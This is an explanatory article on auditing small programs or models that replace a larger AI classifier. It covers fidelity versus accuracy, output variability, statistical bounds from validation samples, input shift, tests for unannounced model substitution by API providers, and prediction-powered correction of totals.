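# Auditing code and small models that replace a larger AI system

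## What a surrogate is and what it means for it to match

A surrogate is a small program or model that replaces a larger AI system and costs less to run. To build one, engineers run the larger system on some inputs, record its outputs, and construct a surrogate that reproduces them. They then test the surrogate on further inputs and, if it does well, stop using the original.

Suppose a company uses a large language model to give each support ticket one of five labels: billing, technical fault, account access, cancellation, or "none of these". An engineer writes a program, mostly keyword rules, that reproduces the model's labels on 2,000 old tickets. She then runs both on 400 new tickets, and they agree on 388 (97%). The company puts the program into use and stops paying for the model. The engineer has not yet checked several things that determine whether 97% agreement justified the switch.

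Some notation helps. The language model is the reference model, f, and the program is the surrogate, g. For a ticket x, f(x) is the model's label and g(x) is the program's. The 2,000 old tickets are the construction examples and the 400 fresh ones are the validation sample. The engineer has to keep the two apart, because a program that merely stored its construction examples would reproduce every one of them. Behind both stands the input distribution D, meaning the tickets the company might receive and how likely each is to arrive. The disagreement rate is

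d = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D,

and fidelity is 1 − d. The 12 mismatches among 400 tickets give an estimate of d, namely 3%. The true d concerns every ticket that D can produce. Engineers who simulate physical systems use the word "surrogate" in much the same way: in *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) it means an approximation developed from a finite number of input-output pairs, with some error at the points nobody sampled. Elsewhere the vocabulary varies. Database researchers call f the oracle and g the proxy, and researchers who work on distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) call them teacher and student.

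The surrogate can be a program, a distilled small model or a decision tree. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had language models write short labelling programs instead of sending every item to the model. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions about the input that ends in a label. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses one only three levels deep, short enough for a person to read in full.

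A tree like that usually serves a different purpose from the ticket program. The original stays in service, and people read the tree to learn how the original decides. Checking that the two give the same answers is then too weak a test. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models and found that models that give the same answer often base it on different parts of the input.

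People mostly replace the original to save money or process more items. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) reports that, at November 2026 list prices, 1,000 contact-centre classification requests cost $1.73 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate paid interface tested, and $0.09 with the cheapest "decision model", a type of model that only picks from a fixed list of answers. At the largest volumes, the original can't process every item. In the system described in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a language model labels about a million items a day and a surrogate covers billions.

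### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a support manager reads the tickets and writes down the correct label for each. A system's accuracy is how often its label matches hers. The model and the program could both be 90% accurate and still not be interchangeable, because they could mislabel different tickets.

Two systems that are each 90% accurate may agree on anything from 80% to 100% of inputs. If each sorts 1,000 tickets, each gets 100 wrong. If they get the same 100 wrong in the same way, they agree on all 1,000. If they have no errors in common, one is right and the other wrong on 200 tickets, so they agree on only 800. A company could then replace one system with the other and see no change in accuracy, even though one ticket in five would go to a different queue. In general, for accuracies a and b, agreement lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − |a − b|.

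The same arithmetic makes a raw fidelity figure hard to interpret. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. Although neither weaker model was trained to copy the strongest, the middle one agrees with it more because it is right more often.

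As a control, they train a second student by the same procedure from a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence and not from copying. The ticket engineer could also build a second program from another model's labels. If that program agreed with f on 96% of tickets, compared with 97% for g, almost all of g's fidelity could have been achieved without f.

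Fidelity limits how far accuracy can move. Replacing f with g changes nothing on tickets where the two agree, so accuracy can rise or fall by at most the disagreement rate, d. If f is 90% accurate and the true disagreement rate is 3%, g's accuracy must be between 87% and 93%. This bound is useful to an owner who has no correct labels but has good reason to trust f.

The two goals still differ whenever f makes mistakes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, studied attackers who copy a model through its public interface, but their definitions apply equally well to an owner copying her own. They distinguish a high-fidelity copy, which should reproduce the original's errors, from a high-accuracy copy, which should try to get those inputs right. When the ticket program correctly files something the model misfiled, that counts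 as a disagreement in the validation sample. Stanton and colleagues likewise observe that, in distillation, a student that outperforms its teacher has to that extent failed to copy it.

Whether an owner wants fidelity or accuracy depends on their practical needs. A company whose staff have arranged their queues around the model's habits may want to keep those habits, errors included. Most owners probably want accuracy and measure fidelity because f's labels are the only ones they have. But high fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict a number. Some surrogates tracked their network closely but predicted the real data worse than linear models fitted directly to that data. They had missed the part of the network's behaviour that made it better than a simple model.

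### Average and worst-case agreement

Fidelity is an average over D, so rare inputs barely affect it. Jagielski and colleagues contrast it with the stricter standard of functional equivalence, which requires f(x) = g(x) for every possible input, including those that D never produces. A functionally equivalent surrogate has a fidelity of 1 under every distribution, but a surrogate with very high fidelity under D may be badly wrong on inputs that D rarely or never produces.

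The set of inputs on which a surrogate and the original disagree can be very small. Jagielski and colleagues describe two-layer networks that give a non-zero output on at most a fraction p^(−k) of their inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and k grows with the width of the network. For images with 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so with k = 3 the fraction is at most about one input in 17 million. If D is uniform over the inputs, a surrogate that always returns zero has a fidelity of at least 99.99999%, even though it gets every non-zero output wrong.

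Ticket sorters also get a small share of unusual inputs like these, such as tickets written in Portuguese or tickets with a pasted log file in which the word "invoice" appears forty times. Keyword rules and a language model are likely to give different results on such tickets, but these are too rare to change the average much.

Agreement can also be measured on particular groups of inputs, a measure between the overall average and the single worst input. Results can differ greatly between groups. For example, Laskar and colleagues tested models on 762 customer requests, 144 of which matched none of the intents the models could choose from. On requests with a listed intent, a decision model called JEV was right 92.1% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 86.4%. On requests without one, JEV was right 21.5% of the time and Gemini 84.7%. Overall, JEV was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 86.1%.

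Now keep those rates and change only the mix. In the test about 19% of requests had no listed intent. If the share were 2%, JEV would score about 90.7% overall and Gemini 86.4%, and JEV would look like the better choice. The two cross at a share of roughly 8%. So a company could check JEV on typical traffic, prefer it with good reason, and see the ranking reverse after a product launch that brings in unfamiliar questions, although neither model had changed. (These are accuracies on synthetic requests and not fidelities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

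One precaution is to compute fidelity separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, lists this among the methods for data with rare classes. The ticket engineer would then have five figures instead of one. She would also see how few tickets some of those figures are based on. If 2% of tickets are cancellations, her sample of 400 contains about eight.

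Counting mistakes by class still gives each one equal weight. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) used language models to sort software issue reports and warned that two models with similar scores can fail for different reasons. One may label reports that describe no bug as bugs in the project, while another may attribute the problem to an outside library whenever a report mentions one. Those errors lead people to do different work.

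For tickets the difference can be large. A billing question that lands in account access costs a colleague a minute to forward. A report of a stolen account filed under "none of these" may cost the customer money. Let h(x, y) be the harm of giving label y to ticket x. Replacing f with g then changes the expected harm per ticket by

E[h(x, g(x)) − h(x, f(x))], with x drawn from D.

Tickets on which the program and the model agree contribute zero, so the engineer only has to read the 12 tickets in her sample where they disagree and estimate the time lost or saved on each. Suppose the model was right on all 12, and 11 of the program's errors waste a minute each while the twelfth wastes five hours. The total is 311 minutes, or about 47 seconds per ticket over the whole sample, and nearly all of it comes from one ticket. Another program that makes 24 one-minute errors disagrees with the model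 twice as often but wastes less than four seconds per ticket. When the program corrects one of the model's mistakes, the term is negative and counts in the program's favour.

Choosing h is difficult, and Laskar and colleagues don't attempt it. They report high-confidence errors and failures on requests without a listed intent as separate figures because "aggregate accuracy can hide these risks". That is a reasonable fallback when people can't agree on h.

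### When the reference model varies between runs

So far f(x) has been a single label. But language models choose each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same ticket can get different labels on different runs. Suppose that for some ticket the reference model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Two runs give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A surrogate that always answers A matches a given run with probability 0.90, so it matches the reference model more often than a second run of the reference model would.

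This holds for any set of answer probabilities. If the reference model gives answer y with probability p(y), two independent runs of it agree with probability equal to the sum of p(y)² over all answers. That sum is at most the largest p(y), which is how often a surrogate that always gives the most common answer agrees with the reference model.

The effect also limits how high measured fidelity can be. Suppose the model always gives the same label on 90% of tickets and splits 60/40 between two labels on the other 10%. The best surrogate that gives one fixed label per ticket then agrees with a single run on an average of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 96% of tickets. The other 4% are all tickets where the model departed from its own usual answer in that run. The engineer's 97% would be slightly above the best expected score for this model, which could happen by chance, but if the model never varied,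 the same score would mean that the surrogate got 12 tickets wrong.

Engineers can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely words. At temperature 0 it should always pick the likeliest. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where language models judged other models' answers over repeated trials, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question it was still 50%. Small numerical differences in how the provider's machines process requests probably cause the remaining flips. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also found that Claude Opus 4.5 was only 95% reproducible at temperature 0 when choosing which software function to call. Some models don't let users change the temperature.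 GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, both used in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text* (2026), are fixed at temperature 1.

The variation also differs between inputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports measurements on several types of chip and several models, in which numerical effects were negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline tickets will therefore vary most, and they are presumably also the ones a surrogate is most likely to get wrong. Subtracting a flat allowance for noise from the disagreement rate would not separate this variation from the surrogate's errors.

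It is better to rerun the reference model on the validation sample itself. Gupta and colleagues ran each of their set-ups three times and measured how many of their 428 issue reports got the same label each time. The ticket engineer would need 800 extra calls, which cost little compared with what she hopes to save. She should make them early, since Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, notes that providers can change a model's behaviour by updating it behind its interface. After such an update, her 2,000 construction examples would record the behaviour of a model she may no longer be able to call.

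### What should count as a match

When f(x) can vary, "the surrogate gives the same answer" needs a more exact definition. For ticket sorting, it is natural to say that g matches if it returns the label the model gives most often for that ticket, because each ticket can go to only one queue and the program should not reproduce the model's occasional mistakes.

The engineer can estimate the most likely label by taking a majority vote over repeated runs. With three runs, the vote picks the more likely label 97% of the time for a ticket that splits 90/10 between two labels, but only 65% of the time for one that splits 60/40. A few reruns are therefore usually enough for clear tickets but help little with borderline ones, though for many of those either label may be defensible.

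Sometimes the minority answers matter. The company may use the model's probabilities to decide which tickets a person should look at, or add up the labels to forecast next month's workload. Then g should reproduce the whole distribution of answers. Stanton and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input is

Σ p_f(y) · log[p_f(y) / p_g(y)], summed over the possible answers y.

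It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when g assigns little probability to answers that f gives often. The table shows the measures for the ticket on which the model splits 90/10 between A and B.

| Surrogate's behaviour | Agreement with a single run of f | Same most likely answer? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | yes | infinite |
| A 90%, B 10% | 82% | yes | 0 |
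| A 60%, B 40% | 58% | yes | 0.23 |

The surrogate with the best agreement has the worst possible divergence, because it gives zero probability to an answer that the model sometimes returns. The perfect copy of the model's behaviour scores eight points lower on agreement because it reproduces the model's variation. Both measures are valid, so an auditor has to decide which one fits the use before she looks at the results.

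Agreement on the top answer is also weak evidence that two models are confident about the same things. Chlenski and colleagues compared models' log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, on yes/no reading questions. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 over those whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 over those whose correct answer was "false". Much of the apparent match came from both models leaning towards the right answer. Neither model is a copy of the other, so a purpose-built surrogate might do better, but checking the two groups of questions separately takes little work and is possible for any surrogate that reports probabilities.

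Neither of these definitions works for free text. If the model also drafts a reply to each ticket, two good drafts will almost never share their exact wording, so the disagreement rate will be close to 100% and useless as a measure. The usual solution is to ask a judge, either a person or another language model, whether the surrogate's reply would be acceptable in place of the original's. This shifts the measurement partway from fidelity back towards accuracy, since the judge applies its own standard and may well prefer a reply that f would never have written.

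Using a model as the judge also adds the judge's errors to the measurement. Laskar and colleagues showed judges pairs of responses in both orders, and one judge, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, picked whichever response came first both times for 45.6% of the pairs. The two strong models used as reference judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had an average agreement of only 0.62 with each other, where 1 is perfect. Together with the flipping verdicts in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, these errors could move a surrogate's acceptance rate by several points with no change in the surrogate. An auditor who relies on such a judge should show it every pair in both orders, repeat the runs, and have a person check some of the verdicts.

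## What agreement on a random sample proves

The ticket engineer found 12 disagreements between the program and the model among 400 tickets. Even if she had found none, the sample would only have limited how often the two could differ, not proved them interchangeable.

### A sample with no disagreements

Let d be the true disagreement rate under D. A ticket drawn at random from D matches with probability 1 − d, so n independent tickets all match with probability (1 − d)^n. The larger d is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. At the 95% level, the engineer can rule out every d that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value she can't rule out solves (1 − d)^n = 0.05, which gives

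d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this limit is close to 3/n unless n is small. Medical statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for n above 30, to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far. The ordinary textbook interval doesn't work here because its width is calculated from the observed rate and is zero when that rate is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the rule of three as very accurate for large n and adds that the exact limit isn't hard to compute.

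| Checks, all clean | 3/n | Exact 95% limit on d | Disagreements still possible per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

After 300 clean checks, a company that handles a million tickets could still send about 10,000 of them to a different queue than the model would have. Lowering the limit on the disagreement rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many checks. To show that the two systems differ on fewer than one ticket in a million, the engineer would have to call the reference model three million times, which is three times as many calls as routing all the company's tickets with it.

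### Samples with some disagreements

The same reasoning works when the sample contains disagreements. If the true disagreement rate is p, the number of disagreements X among n independent checks follows a binomial distribution. For k observed disagreements, the exact 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from the p at which Pr[X ≥ k] = 0.025 to the p at which Pr[X ≤ k] = 0.025. Statistical software computes these endpoints as the 0.025 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 0.975 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

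For 12 disagreements in 400 tickets, the interval for the disagreement rate is 1.6% to 5.2%, so the true fidelity of the engineer's program, measured at 97%, could be anywhere from 94.8% to 98.4%. That range is too wide to distinguish her program from the control in the previous section, a second program built from another model's labels, which agreed with f on 96% of tickets. On 400 tickets, her program would disagree with f 12 times and the control 16 times. Even if the two programs never disagreed with f on the same ticket, assigning each of the 28 disagreements to a program by a fair coin flip would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

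This interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so with no disagreements its upper limit is about 3.7/n. An owner who needs only an upper limit can allow the whole 5% at that end, which gives about 3/n for a sample with no disagreements and 4.8% for 12 disagreements in 400 checks. A single disagreement in 300 checks raises this limit from 1.0% to 1.6%.

The 95% refers to the procedure. If the engineer computes the exact ceiling for every surrogate she tests, however many disagreements she finds, it will be too low for at most about one in twenty. To claim that this particular program has a 95% chance of being under its ceiling, she would need to say how likely she thought each value of d was before the test. If she thought them all equally likely, a clean sample gives a ceiling of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is almost the same as the exact one.

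### Checks that repeat one another

The formula (1 − d)^n assumes that each check is an independent draw. Suppose the engineer takes 300 consecutive tickets from a week with an outage, and they fall into 30 groups of ten near-identical complaints. The program and the model will each treat all ten tickets in a group alike. She has in effect made only 30 checks, so finding no disagreements limits d to 9.5% instead of 1%.

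Usually the overlap is only partial. Survey statisticians account for it by dividing the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 300 tickets count as about 81 independent ones, and the ceiling is roughly 3.7%. The engineer can avoid the problem by drawing tickets at random from the whole archive, since each random draw is independent of the last even when the archive is full of near-copies. Running the model three times on each of 400 tickets shows how much the model varies on those tickets, but it doesn't produce 1,200 independent checks.

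### Choosing among candidates

Engineers usually test several programs or versions before choosing one. Suppose a language model writes 100 candidate programs, and an engineer runs them all on the same 300 tickets and keeps one that makes no mistakes. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of making no mistakes on 300 tickets. If all 100 candidates are wrong on 1% of inputs, about five should pass. The engineer would report no mistakes on the sample, even though the program she kept is no more accurate than the other 99.

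To correct for this, she needs a rate ε so high that probably none of the K candidates with a disagreement rate above ε would pass. Each such candidate passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). The chance that at least one passes is no more than the sum of these chances, K·e^(−εn). Setting that to 0.05 gives

ε = ln(K/0.05)/n.

For K = 100 and n = 300 this is about 2.5%, compared with 1% for a program she had fixed in advance. The formula holds even if the candidates are nearly identical, though it is then stricter than it needs to be. The figure grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 4.1% for 10,000 and 5.6% for a million.

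Counting K correctly is harder. An engineer who finds three disagreements, patches three rules and reruns the same tickets has tried only two programs, but she wrote the second to fit the sample. K has to include every program she might have written if the sample had been different, and nobody can list them all. It is much simpler to set aside a second sample and use it once, on the finished program. If there are no disagreements on 300 fresh tickets, the limit is 1% again, however many candidates came before.

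### When the inputs change

A sample from D limits the disagreement rate under D. After the switch the tickets come from some other distribution, D′, because products, customers and seasons change. If no input has become more than B times as likely, so that D′(x) ≤ B·D(x) for every x, then the new disagreement rate is

d′ = Σ D′(x)·1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ B · Σ D(x)·1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] = B·d,

where 1[…] equals 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. If the share of tickets from the mobile app doubles and nothing else grows faster, a ceiling of 1% becomes 2%. The rate only rises that far if all the disagreements were among the app tickets.

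The bound is nearly useless for rare inputs that become common. If Portuguese tickets go from 0.2% of traffic to 10%, B is 50 and the bound on d′ is 50%. A second bound is tighter in this case. The disagreement rate can't rise by more than the total probability that moved to inputs that became more likely, which is 9.8 percentage points here, so d′ is at most 1% + 9.8% = 10.8%.

Suppose the archive contained no Portuguese tickets, and the company then opens an office in Brazil. Portuguese tickets had probability zero under D, so no finite B exists. The program could misfile every one of them without changing d, so even a million checks on old tickets would not detect this. If Portuguese tickets make up a tenth of the new traffic, the disagreement rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. To find out, the engineer has to collect some Portuguese tickets and run both systems on them.

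Two models can get similar scores on one kind of question and very different scores on another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to language models. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the scores were 3.3% and 14.4%, though this gap is imprecise because it amounts to about three of only 30 problems. A buyer who checked only average scores on science questions would have had little reason to suspect a swap.

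### Sampling rare classes on purpose

Cancellations are 2% of traffic, so a random sample of 400 tickets contains about eight. Even if all of them match, the upper bound on the disagreement rate for cancellations is 31%. To lower it to 1% by random sampling, the engineer would need about 15,000 tickets, nearly all of them from classes she already knows well. With stratified sampling, she divides the tickets into groups, called strata, and decides how many to draw at random from each, so she can reach the same bound with 300 cancellations.

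She can still estimate the overall disagreement rate, d = Σ W_s·d_s, where W_s is stratum s's share of the traffic and d_s is its disagreement rate, estimated from that stratum's own sample. A raw average would give cancellations more weight than they have in real traffic, because she deliberately oversampled them. If she wants ceilings for all five classes that all hold at once with 95% confidence, she must correct for having five, as with the candidates. The ceiling for a class whose sample has no disagreements is then ln(5/0.05)/n, or about 1.5% for 300 checks.

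Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of an average by making the number of checks in each stratum proportional to W_s times the standard deviation within it. Suppose disagreements are equally common everywhere, but each one wastes 300 minutes in a class with 2% of the tickets and one minute in all the others. The products are then in the ratio 0.02 × 300 to 0.98 × 1, or about 6 to 1. If the engineer can make 400 checks and wants to estimate the average harm, about 344 should go to the rare class.

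The engineer needs to know which stratum a ticket belongs to before she pays for the model's label. The program's own label is free, but it only helps her find false alarms, which are among the tickets that g calls cancellations. The cancellations that g missed are scattered among the other 98% of tickets, and those errors probably do more harm. If the company has kept the model's past labels, she can draw from the tickets that f called cancellations, leaving out those she used to build the program, and run g on them at almost no cost. Otherwise she can use a crude filter, such as any ticket that mentions closing an account, though it will miss some cancellations.

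### Comparing replies that vary between runs

All these limits depend on counting matches, and free-text replies almost never match, so the engineer needs to check whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this, built to find out whether companies that sell access to open models such as Meta's Llama serve the published versions.

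The tester sends the same prompts to both systems several times and measures how similar the replies are. Similarity here is the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). Gao and colleagues then compute a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)],

where k is the similarity, y and y′ are two replies from the first system, and z and z′ are two from the second. If the systems have the same distribution, replies are as similar across systems as within them, and the MMD is zero.

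The ticket from the previous section, for which the model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, shows how the MMD works. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't, so that E[k(y, y′)] for the model is the 0.82 found there. The MMD is 0.82 + 1 − 2 × 0.90 = 0.02 for a surrogate that always answers A, 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18 for one that answers A 60% of the time, and 0 for a perfect copy. The surrogate that always answers A had the best raw agreement, but the perfect copy has a lower MMD.

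An estimate from a finite sample will never be exactly zero. To judge whether it is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool the replies, then repeatedly shuffle them into two groups and recompute the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, she concludes that the systems differ.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money) and watermarking, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. When a model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for a single pass, the test detected the change more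 than half the time.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published model. Eleven failed. One of them, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, was at a distance of 0.03 from the published model, about as far as GPT-3.5-Turbo is from Llama-3 8B. The endpoints of Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

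The test has two drawbacks for someone auditing a surrogate. First, a pass doesn't limit how different the surrogate could be unless the auditor knows the test's power against the differences she cares about, whereas a clean sample of matches puts an upper limit on d. When Zhang and colleagues tried the test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it missed 18.7% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the cases with no substitution. Second, a distilled model almost certainly differs from its teacher somewhere, so with enough replies the test will reject it even if the difference is harmless. The size of the MMD is more useful than the pass or fail result, but it is only a rough guide to quality. On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues found that it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

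### Providers that change the model unannounced

The test is better suited to checking, before any audit of g, whether f is still the same model. If a provider serves a cheaper version without saying so, it has replaced the reference model with a surrogate of its own. If that happens after the engineer collects her 2,000 construction examples but before she validates the program, her disagreement rate will measure how often the program differs from a model it wasn't built to copy.

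Deliberate substitution is hard to catch if the provider does it only some of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed replies from a full-precision Llama model with replies from an 8-bit version. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version, compared with a median power of 77.4% in the original simulations. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to tell original from quantized models, but these did no better than guessing.

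Comparing outputs at the most deterministic setting doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several providers, always asking for the most likely token, and the replies never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

More sensitive methods need more access. A model's token probabilities reveal much smaller changes than its text does. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a one-token prompt and a one-token reply are enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned these probabilities. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a local copy of the genuine model, so it can't be used on closed models. Cai and colleagues favour secure hardware that certifies which model is running. In their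 trial it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but the provider has to agree to install it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first token. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. With three replies to each of five such prompts, the method scored 0.90 at detecting small changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly monitoring at that level would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to temperature 0, scored 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

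They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. For one of the eight, the provider's public changelog confirmed that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had begun going to a different model with 14 billion. If the ticket engineer reran the model at temperature 0 to measure its variation, she may already have suitable prompts. The tickets whose labels flipped are good candidates, and she can resend a few of them before each round of checks.

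Several 2026 methods are designed for auditing resellers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the auditor repeatedly asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, at an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit. But it could also reject an endpoint that served the claimed model with different settings.

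False alarms of this kind matter because they can lead auditors to accuse honest sellers. To address them, *API-TAIL* (2026) first estimates the single temperature that best explains the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that are still improbable at that temperature. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a modest change of temperature triggered the alarm 8% of the time, barely above the background rate, while a swapped model produced a signal 13 times as strong.

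*KBF* (2026) reports catching all 155 substitutions that would save a seller money and rejecting none of 16 honest controls. Under the rule for clean samples, 16 controls with no rejections are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. The same rule would put the ceiling for missed substitutions at 1.9% if the 155 cases were independent. They are far from independent because they are pairings of the same 16 endpoints, so the true ceiling is higher.

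Correctly identifying the model behind an endpoint doesn't establish how the endpoint behaves. Zhang and colleagues audited 24 reseller endpoints, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which matches a model's replies to those of known models. One that passed, which sold Gemini-2.5-flash, also passed Gao and colleagues' test on both the science and the mathematics questions. Yet on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it gave the same answer as the official service only about half the time, and its accuracy was around 37%, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A buyer with a medical product would have needed to test the endpoint on a sample of medical questions to detect the difference.

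### Correcting a total

If the support company only wants to know how many cancellation requests it received last month, it doesn't need every label to be right. A surrogate with known errors can still help estimate that number through prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the variants that have appeared since.

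Let f(x) be 1 if the model calls a ticket a cancellation and 0 otherwise, and define g(x) likewise for the program. The program runs on all N tickets. The model runs on a random sample of n of them. The estimated share of cancellations is

(1/N)·Σ g(x) over all N tickets + (1/n)·Σ [f(x) − g(x)] over the sample.

The sum on the left is the program's own count. The sum on the right measures how far that count is off, on average, and corrects it. If a person labels the sample, her labels replace the model's labels, f, and the total moves towards the true count instead of the count the model's labels would give.

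Suppose the program marks 3,000 of 100,000 tickets (3%) as cancellations. The engineer runs the model on 1,000 random tickets. The model finds 14 cancellations that the program missed and rejects 4 that the program had marked. The correction is (14 − 4)/1,000, or one percentage point, which raises the estimate to 4%, or 4,000 tickets.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Program's count, uncorrected | 3,000 | 2,890 to 3,110 |
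| The 1,000 model labels alone | 4,000 | 2,790 to 5,210 |
| Prediction-powered | 4,000 | 3,160 to 4,840 |

The uncorrected count has by far the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The corrected count's interval is about 30% narrower than the one from the model's labels alone. Without the program, the engineer would need about 2,100 model labels instead of 1,000 to get an interval that narrow.

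None of this corrects individual tickets. The two systems disagreed on 18 of the 1,000 tickets in the sample, so they probably disagree on about 1,800 across the month. About 1,400 customers who want to cancel are still in the wrong queue, and the method can't identify them. Missed and false cancellations partly offset each other in the total, but both leave tickets in the wrong queue.

The program can also make the estimate worse. When the labelled sample is a small part of the data, the method is more precise than the labels alone only if f − g varies less than f does. In the example, the variance of f − g is 0.018 and the variance of f is 0.038. If the two systems agreed about cancellations on only 95% of tickets, the variance of f − g would be about 0.05, and the engineer would estimate the 4% share of cancellations more precisely by ignoring the program.

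*PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving the program a weight, which it estimates from the data and lowers when the program is uninformative. On deforestation data with a large labelled sample, the original method did worse than the labels alone, and PPI++ did better than both. With few labels, estimating the weight adds error. In the experiments of *No Free Lunch* (2025), intervals that used the same labels to set the weight and to make the correction contained the true value less often than ordinary intervals did. Splitting the labels in two and using each part to set the weight for the other largely fixed this.

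The correction also needs a random sample that the engineer did not use to build the program. If she used only tickets that customers had complained about, f − g would be too large on average and she would overcorrect. If she used her 2,000 construction examples, f − g would be zero on every one of them, because she built the program to reproduce those labels. The correction would then be zero, and she would report the uncorrected count of 3,000 cancellations with unwarranted confidence. Song and colleagues call this reuse "double-dipping". In their test on house prices, where the overlap was less extreme, it still produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

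## Why examples do not determine a program

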